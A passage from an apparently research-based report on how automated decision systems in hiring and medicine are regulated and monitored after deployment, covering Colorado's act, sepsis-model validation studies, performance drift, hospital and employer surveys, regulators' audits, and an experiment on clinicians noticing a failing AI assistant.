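Business groups objected to both the presumption and the timetable. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrower and closer to the wording of the act. The Chamber asked for an analysis of the costs and at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. That complaint is reasonable given that the rules appeared six weeks before their start date, but it is a weaker argument against the presumption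 itself, because only the employer knows what its recruiter read.

Civil society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, urged stronger rules. Weak enforcement is one reason for concern. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 employers generally have 60 days to correct a violation before any action, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

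The employer is also the first to judge whether its evidence rebuts the presumption. If it decides the act doesn't apply, it may send no notice, and the applicant may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

A lawsuit has made enforcement even less certain. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law, partly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). A magistrate judge then barred penalties and investigations for violations occurring up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

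It is unclear whether this order protects employers under the new act. Staney, writing on 3 December, assumes it does and adds that the rules have been adopted but are not yet final. Baker McKenzie reports that the parties asked to pause the case until there were rules for the 2024 law "or any successor legislation", but describes the ban on investigations as applying to the 2024 law. xAI's original complaint also challenged provisions on algorithmic discrimination in a law Colorado has since replaced, so xAI may need different arguments against the new one.

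### One recruiter under each law

The recruiter with a ranked list of 400 applicants and 20 interview places has several options, such as inviting the top 20 without opening an application, or spending six hours reading the top 60 applications, at six minutes each, and choosing 20 from those. The table applies the laws as if they were all in force and covered this employer. A court might read them differently, especially for the 340 applicants whose applications nobody would open under the second option.

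| | Recruiter invites the top 20 unread | Recruiter reads 60 applications and chooses 20 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies |
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Article 22A | Rejections are probably solely automated | Rejections among the 60 probably are not; the other 340 probably are |
| California | System probably counts as ADMT | Human involvement is probably sufficient for the 60, but not for the other 340 |
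| Colorado | Presumption applies and is hard to rebut | Presumption applies; employer can probably rebut it for the 60 with good records, but not for the other 340 |

The same recruiter can therefore provide meaningful review for some applicants and none for others. An employer hides this difference if it calls the whole process "human-led" because someone chose the final 20.

Reading all 400 applications at the same pace would take 40 hours, while glancing at each for ten seconds would take just over an hour. If a law exempted any system in which a human looked at every application, both approaches would qualify, and most employers would have a strong reason to choose the glance. Tests of authority, evidence and time make the quicker option harder to defend, but only if someone checks the records.

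These tests can also fit poorly with blind review, such as DWP's checks on benefit advances. A reviewer who never sees the output cannot meet the part of California's test that requires analysing it. In Colorado, hiding the score from everyone involved in the decision might prevent the presumption, but the act could still apply if the software determined which applications the recruiter received.

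### Medical devices

Colorado's act exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees and most non-employment decisions by healthcare organisations. Federal device law instead requires the manufacturer to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. A significant change to the product usually requires another submission.

This is awkward for a model that needs regular retraining. Since 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

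1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make.
2. A protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, a company might plan to retrain a deterioration model every year on data from new hospitals. The protocol could require the new version to reach 80% sensitivity on a separate set of patients without producing more false alarms than the old one. Under the plan, the company could release the new version without another submission only if it met both requirements.

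A plan of this kind controls deliberate changes to the model. It may not detect a decline in performance when the model stays the same but the patients or treatments change. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a gradual loss of calibration may never produce an incident that anyone traces to the software.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered metrics, data sources, signs of drift, triggers for a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. The agency said it was gathering information, not proposing new requirements. In January 2026, it revised its guidance on clinical decision support, but the revision concerned which software it regulates as a device, not how manufacturers should monitor it.

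Under a 2016 federal law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also relaxed its approach to some products that give a single recommendation instead of several options. The exemption depends on what the software is for and what it lets clinicians review, and does not require evidence that they actually carry out the review.

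## What has happened to medical models followed after deployment

Some follow-up studies measure a model in live use. Others train a model on old records and test it on newer ones to see how its performance would have changed over time if a hospital had relied on it. Several teams have tested Epic's model for sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Their results show that how well a model appears to perform can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined and which hospital is studied.

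### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged the other 843 patients with sepsis, but staff had given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of them anyway.

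The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that definition by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

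A later study at a single medical centre used an even stricter test, counting only predictions made before the first sign of treatment, such as an order for a blood culture. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. In 85% of the sepsis cases, those signs came before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore seems to have come from steps clinicians had already taken.

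None of this is evidence of drift. The Michigan study found that the model's performance there did not match Epic's figures, not that it had declined. A hospital could have discovered such a mismatch by testing the model on its own patients before switching on the alerts.

A low AUROC also doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki describes a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. As with the Stanford alerts, a weak score can still help if staff respond to it well. The 1,709 patients whose sepsis the model missed in Michigan did not necessarily go untreated.

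### A surge in alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later looked at whether the numbers matched the nurses' impression. They compared alerts at hospitals in four health systems three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first case:

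| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier ones. Even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would have risen to 14%. The other seven points came from additional alerts.

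The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the model had become worse. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. Michigan had to decide whether to keep the alerts on before anyone could answer these questions.

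### Epic's second model

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The old model was a form of logistic regression, while the new one combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records.

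Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new model through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, starting as soon as each system switched to it. The old model kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, the results were consistent with Epic's tests, which gave 0.83 to 0.86.

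The comparison may slightly favour the new model. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and the new model's alerts could prompt those orders while the old model's could not. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely.

Performance still varied a good deal between sites. The alert threshold for each site was chosen to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last row of the table is a recalculation that counts the excluded cases as missed.

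| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity with excluded cases as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different result. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard these early scores as too erratic. That is a fair way to test the scores the model is meant to produce, but the excluded patients also had sepsis, and the model gave no usable warning for them.

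The number of false alarms depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Staff would have to assess 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any time during the stay, but 24 to 69 to find one who did so within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the workload without making the remaining alerts more accurate. The study was not designed to show whether the new model saved lives.

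An improved model also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Models tested on later records

Researchers can test whether a model's performance declines with age by applying it to several years of old records with known outcomes. Young and Steele (2022), as summarised by Guan and colleagues, used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals, covering 2016 to 2018, to test models that predict at emergency admission whether a patient will die in hospital. They tracked the four best models over two and a half years, using AUROC, accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity). The models remained effective for more than a year after training, but their performance gradually declined, and Young and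 Steele concluded that the models would need retraining.

The Maryland study also found that ten-fold cross-validation was a poor guide to how long a model would last. In this common test, a developer splits the data into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test. If the split is random, every test part comes from the same period as the training data, so the test can't show how the model will perform on later data. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* examined the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that in 21 of them the researchers had ignored time when splitting their data. The other two papers were unclear about how the data had been split.

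A model's AUROC does not always show that its performance has declined. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before but lost calibration. For example, suppose one group's risk falls from 20% to 10% and another's from 4% to 2%. A model that still predicts 20% and 4% puts the groups in the right order, so its AUROC may hardly change, but it predicts twice as many injuries as occur. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would treat the first group unnecessarily.

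*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* traced much of this kind of overprediction to falling event rates, in models of kidney injury and hospital deaths. Models of every type lost calibration, but regression models needed checking and updating more often than machine-learning models.

No clinician saw the predictions in these studies of old records, so the predictions could not have changed the outcomes, as they can in live follow-up. But because the models had no users, the studies can't show whether anyone would have noticed the decline or whether it would have affected a patient.

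### Failures that appeared only in live use

Recent studies have followed deployed models more closely by recording every prediction. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) introduced MedLog, a standard format for such records, and tried it in four places. Each entry can include what the model received, what it produced, what staff did next and what happened to the patient.

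The University Hospital of Bern logged alarms from BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure, for 212 admissions over about three months. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms did come in the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

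The log also revealed a more dangerous fault that bedside staff had not reported. One of BEACON's inputs is lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to associate recent tests with higher risk, because doctors order them when they are worried about a patient. A patient's score could therefore fall, suggesting recovery, only because nobody had repeated the test.

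BEACON's developers had already tested for this problem and found only a minor effect. However, their test left out periods with missing lactate or blood pressure readings, which are the periods when the data go stale. The fault was probably there from the start, but its size became clear only from live records.

Noori and colleagues also used a CUSUM chart to track the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women. For circulatory failure, the chart briefly crossed its warning limit (0.231 against a limit of 0.225). They attributed the spike to the small number of patients in each 18-day period. That is plausible, though the AUROC did differ over the whole pilot, at 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men.

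A much larger log came from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, which use an Epic model to predict missed appointments. It covered 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients between May and December 2025. The model's AUROC was 0.646 overall and fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. The model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 59%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error would barely have changed an overall calibration figure.

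A missed appointment usually matters less than an undetected organ failure. But the New York results show that a model can do badly under particular conditions and recover when they pass, which an annual average would hide.

### What had changed

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The paper's examples, together with the follow-up studies, point to five main sources of change.

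Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective breast cancer screening study by de Vries and colleagues in which a subtle update to the mammography machine's software altered the images. The AI model had not changed, but the share of women it would have recalled for further tests tripled. A count of recalls could have revealed this before any cancer diagnoses came in, and the remedy was to reset the decision threshold for the new software. Bern replaced its patient data system in 2024, which was a more obvious change. Before the trial began, the team matched the new data to BEACON's inputs, tested the model on records from the new system and ran it silently for a short period.

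**Measurement and laboratory tests.** A model receives only measurements of a patient's condition, so a change in how or when staff take them can alter its output. Stale lactate results had this effect in Bern. Rotalinti and colleagues give a simpler example in which the bulbs in an eye-test light box dim with age, making patients' sight appear worse than it is.

**Coding and definitions.** Hospitals have moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, and the two editions define some diagnoses differently. Sepsis models have also performed poorly in hospitals that define sepsis differently from the hospital where the model was trained. In such cases, part of the apparent decline may come from the labels, because a model that makes the same predictions about the same patients can score lower when the definition of the disease changes.

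The patients a model sees after deployment can differ from those in its training data. Many cancer screening programmes stopped during the pandemic, and when they resumed, they found more cancers, and more of them at an advanced stage. In MedLog's pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, which followed 15 patients with tetanus, the model kept raising alerts while patients were recovering, probably because most of its training data came from the first five days in hospital.

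Early models for diagnosing COVID-19 had no input for vaccination, and their performance changed once vaccines arrived. Guan and colleagues also cite research by Chen and colleagues, which found that systems trained on older hospital orders were worse at predicting doctors' later decisions than those trained on recent orders, because clinical practice had changed.

Researchers often can't separate these causes. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines British heart operations. Guan and colleagues report that the study followed five models on data from 2012 to 2019, found strong evidence that their performance declined, and attributed the decline to changes in the data and in the importance of different variables. A hospital couldn't tell from this statistical description whether surgeons had changed their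 methods or begun operating on different patients.

### Stable models and the missing denominator

Some models have held up well. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) tested a model that predicts at admission whether an adult will die in hospital. Across 75,247 hospital stays, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89, and results on new patients were similar to those on past records from several sites. This is good evidence that the model's ranking of patients carried over to new settings, but weaker evidence that its performance will last, since the kidney injury models also kept their ranking while their probabilities became inaccurate.

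At the University of California San Diego, a language model extracts information from patients' notes for reports on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found no sign of a shift there over three months. When they repeatedly asked the model the same question about the same patient, its answers agreed 95% of the time on average, and 86% of the time when it had to identify an infection from free text. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and three months is shorter than the year or more for which the Maryland models remained effective.

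Counting the declines and stable cases in published studies can't show how often medical models deteriorate, because nobody chose these models at random. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) searched for work on monitoring clinical AI up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that met its criteria. A third were simulations and another third were opinion papers or narrative reviews. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the monitoring method in a clinic, at a time when the US list of authorised AI medical devices had 692 entries.

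Selective publication could make decline look more or less common than it is. A dramatic failure in a famous product is easier to publish than a routine check that finds nothing, which would lead to overestimates. But a vendor that discovers a fault may correct it and tell only its customers, and a hospital that never checks won't find any decline to report, which would lead to underestimates.

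## Surveys and inspections of what organisations do

Since 2023, surveys, official audits and a regulator's enquiries have examined how many organisations check their AI systems after launch, and whether the people they assign to review AI output actually do so. Most of the evidence is self-reported. Where a regulator or an auditor looked more closely, in British recruitment and in New York, the findings were less favourable than the organisations' own accounts.

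### Surveillance plans for medical devices

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, citing a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues. The reviewers looked for prospective studies for surveillance after release, meaning studies that collect data on new patients, rather than plans. They read the public documents on 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found such a study for 62 of the devices (9%).

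The 9% is therefore a share of documents. A manufacturer may monitor a device without the FDA's document mentioning it, and another may describe a study that it never completes. The figure is also weak evidence about hospital warning scores, since 77% of the devices were for radiology.

The same documents often lack the information a hospital would need to monitor a device itself. Only 46% gave detailed results from performance studies, and 63% gave no sample size. A hospital can't tell whether a device has got worse without an initial performance figure. For more than half of these devices, it would have to ask the manufacturer for that figure or measure it locally.

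*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events after release, and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than for other devices that took the same route to market. These low rates are less reassuring because gradual declines in performance do not reliably lead to reports.

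### What American hospitals report

The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year, with federal funding. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Those hospitals reported the following checks:

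| Check | On all or most models | On some or few models | On any model | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses the same survey but gives a lower figure, 58%, for evaluation and monitoring after launch, because it counts only hospitals that check all or most of their models. The 79% figure also includes hospitals that check fewer, such as one that monitors its sepsis model and ignores five others.

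The same difference can make progress look greater than it was. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models rose substantially from 2023 to 2024, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 survey and, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 shares for all or most models, so comparing them with the 82% and 74% for 2024 would overstate the increase.

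Even the lower figures may overstate how much monitoring takes place. The survey asked about evaluation "or" monitoring, so a single check one month after launch could count as much as a weekly comparison with labels. The answers don't show how many cases a hospital examined or what it did about a bad result. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals with good AI governance may also have been more likely to respond, and the weighting can't correct for that.

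The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, yet nearly a fifth of respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone checked the models after launch. If the table's percentages share a denominator, as they appear to, only about 3% said that nobody did.

Hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they had developed their models themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Nong's analysis, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. For safety, local checks matter more when a model is bought in, because it has usually learned from other hospitals' patients. The results of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, for example, were far from the vendor's figures. In 2024, 80% of hospitals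 with predictive AI got at least some of it from the supplier of their electronic records.

In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each provide a line of defence. But these figures don't show whether any of those accountable actually evaluate the AI.

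The amount of AI that hospitals need to monitor is growing quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of consultations (73% of hospitals), and 34% used it to write discharge summaries. The survey covered adoption but not local checks. The 2024 figures on checks are for predictive models, whose output is easier to score than free text.

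### British employers and the candidates nobody reads

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gathered evidence from over 30 employers about how they automate recruitment. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), concludes that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions, and that their safeguards fall short of what such decisions require.

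Most of the employers, however, thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand (see the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*). Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

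The ICO describes an employer whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the colour and a copy of the candidate's answers, and has been trained to review every score. But the manager starts with the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, so those decisions are solely automated even though a person made the final click. By contrast, it finds meaningful involvement in the case of a recruiter who weighs every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides.

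The ICO found that both kinds of decision can occur in the same hiring round, much as in the hypothetical case of the recruiter who reads 60 of 400 applications. A manager has considered each successful candidate, but an unsuccessful one may have been rejected on a score alone. The manager may therefore notice that the tool has overrated a candidate it marked green, but is likely to miss a good candidate it marked red.

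Recruiters and psychologists help choose what a hiring tool measures and how much weight each quality gets. The ICO does not count this as human involvement in the tool's decisions, because design happens long before any decision about a particular candidate and can't change that candidate's result. It expects employers either to give every candidate meaningful human involvement or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards.

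These findings come from volunteers, and the ICO stresses that its work was "not an audit or investigation". The sample is too small and self-selected to give a national rate, but it is unlikely to exaggerate the problem, because employers who volunteer to show a regulator their hiring process probably expect it to look respectable. More seriously, as the ICO's *Key findings* acknowledges, the work covered organisations' processes and not outcomes, so it can't show how many suitable candidates missed out on a job because nobody read their answers.

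The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. These answers are also self-reported, and Zinc has a commercial interest in recruitment, but respondents had little reason to invent such an admission.

The regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be using automated decisions, and they have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to Business News Wales' *ICO report highlights safeguards for automated decision making in hiring process*. It will take another review to establish whether managers now read the applications rated red.

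### How New York City enforces its hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This calculation is practical because it doesn't require data on which candidates were suitable, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

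In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how well employers comply.

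The department had also checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

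This is stronger evidence than a survey because the auditors made the calls themselves and repeated the department's checks on the same material. But they were reviewing what companies had published, and a hiring manager can ignore a bias audit that meets every formal requirement. The 17 problems are potential violations that no court has confirmed.

Many employers may have published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public bias audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits they found, in 44 reports, covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some of the other companies may not use such tools in the city, and some may be breaking the law. Others may not be covered, because the law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement.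 An employer that regards its tool only as decision support, as most of the British employers did, could therefore decide that it does not have to publish an audit.

### Public agencies without a full list

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the use of AI by New York City agencies in 2023, including the police and the children's services department, and described their approach as "incomplete and ad hoc". A follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of its tools. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI systems, which it would need to monitor them all, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise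 concerns.

The underlying weakness is that much of the system is voluntary. Agencies decide for themselves which tools to report, and some risk assessments happen only if the agency agrees. The city replied that its annual report in March listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could reflect better reporting, greater use of AI or both, and nobody can tell which without an independent count. City law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, with powers to evaluate tools and a process for complaints. By September, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further.

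New York State's own agencies did no better in an April 2025 audit. Government Technology reports that some use AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls or catch fraudulent driving licence applications. More than a year after issuing an AI policy, the state's technology office had no inventory of the systems in use, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025), and the policy left each agency to decide what responsible use meant. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* adds that none of the agencies regularly audited its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability. Only the motor vehicles department had internal rules on AI, and it exempted its facial recognition system from them. BABL AI has an interest in the finding because it sells AI audits, but it is summarising a public report.

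Both audits examined how agencies govern AI, not how well the systems work. An agency without an inventory or regular checks may still be using an accurate tool, but it has no evidence that the tool is accurate.

### Why organisations do so little

Rao and colleagues collected explanations at NIST's three workshops in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They combined these with their literature review and sorted the obstacles common to all kinds of monitoring into five groups:

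- a lack of trusted methods and tools;
- poor visibility, including too little sharing of information about data, model components and incidents;
- the pace of change;
- organisations' incentives and culture;
- the resources required, such as staff with the right skills as systems expand.

Other obstacles are specific to one kind of monitoring, such as detecting drift, keeping logs across scattered systems, or measuring how people and AI influence each other over time. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, how much of the work to automate and how to avoid burdening users. They repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, from field studies to incident tracking.

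This material can show which obstacles practitioners see, but not how common each one is or which matters most. Attendees were already interested in monitoring, and their suggestions helped expand the collection of papers from 23 to 87. NIST also had advanced generative systems particularly in mind, so the mix of obstacles may differ for a small classifier in a benefits office.

The surveys and audits nevertheless fit several of the explanations. Cost is the clearest, since hospitals with higher margins do more local checks. According to Healthcare Dive, commenters warned the FDA that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI. The AHA asked the agency to require manufacturers to do more monitoring. Its members would save money, but the request makes some sense because a manufacturer could spread the cost across every hospital that uses its product. The manufacturer would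 still need the hospitals' outcome data, so the problem of information sharing would remain.

Incentives are harder to change because they are often the reason for buying the system. The ICO points out that employers adopt automated recruitment to reduce human labour. An employer that made its managers read every application the tool had marked red would lose much of the time it bought the tool to save, and any good candidates they found would be evidence against the tool.

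## Experiments on clinicians who review AI advice

Surveys and inspections can show that an organisation has assigned a reviewer, but rarely how many errors the reviewer catches. Experimenters can count the errors caught because they choose cases with known diagnoses, decide when the AI's advice will be wrong, and record how clinicians respond.

### A heart-sound assistant that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians notice when an AI system begins to fail. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten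 recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten, and none for the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the image on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think for themselves before the AI's answer can influence them.

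Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants overruled enough good advice to score below the AI's 90%. In the last three blocks, when the AI was poor, they rejected enough bad advice to score above it, but they were less accurate than the second group's initial unaided answers. Those unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings can't explain the fall in final accuracy.

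Judging first did not help. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, close to chance, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is roughly −2 to 27 points. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although the accuracy of those answers had not, and their trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth.

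Only six participants (12.5%) reported the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. A rough calculation suggests why it was hard to notice at first. If a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right on a given recording, the doctor would disagree with the AI on about three recordings in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the fourth. The differences between the early blocks are easy to put down to chance, and the doctor can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong.

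Anyone with the correct diagnoses could have detected the malfunction much more easily. A system that was really 96% accurate would make four or more errors in a block of ten recordings less than once in 2,000 blocks, so the second block alone would have been enough to raise an alarm. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

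The experiment has several limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers can't rule out order effects. A fall to zero accuracy within 40 recordings is more abrupt than most drift. The mismatched sound and image appeared in the same block as the worst advice, so the researchers can't separate their effects in that block.

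### Planted errors in mammograms

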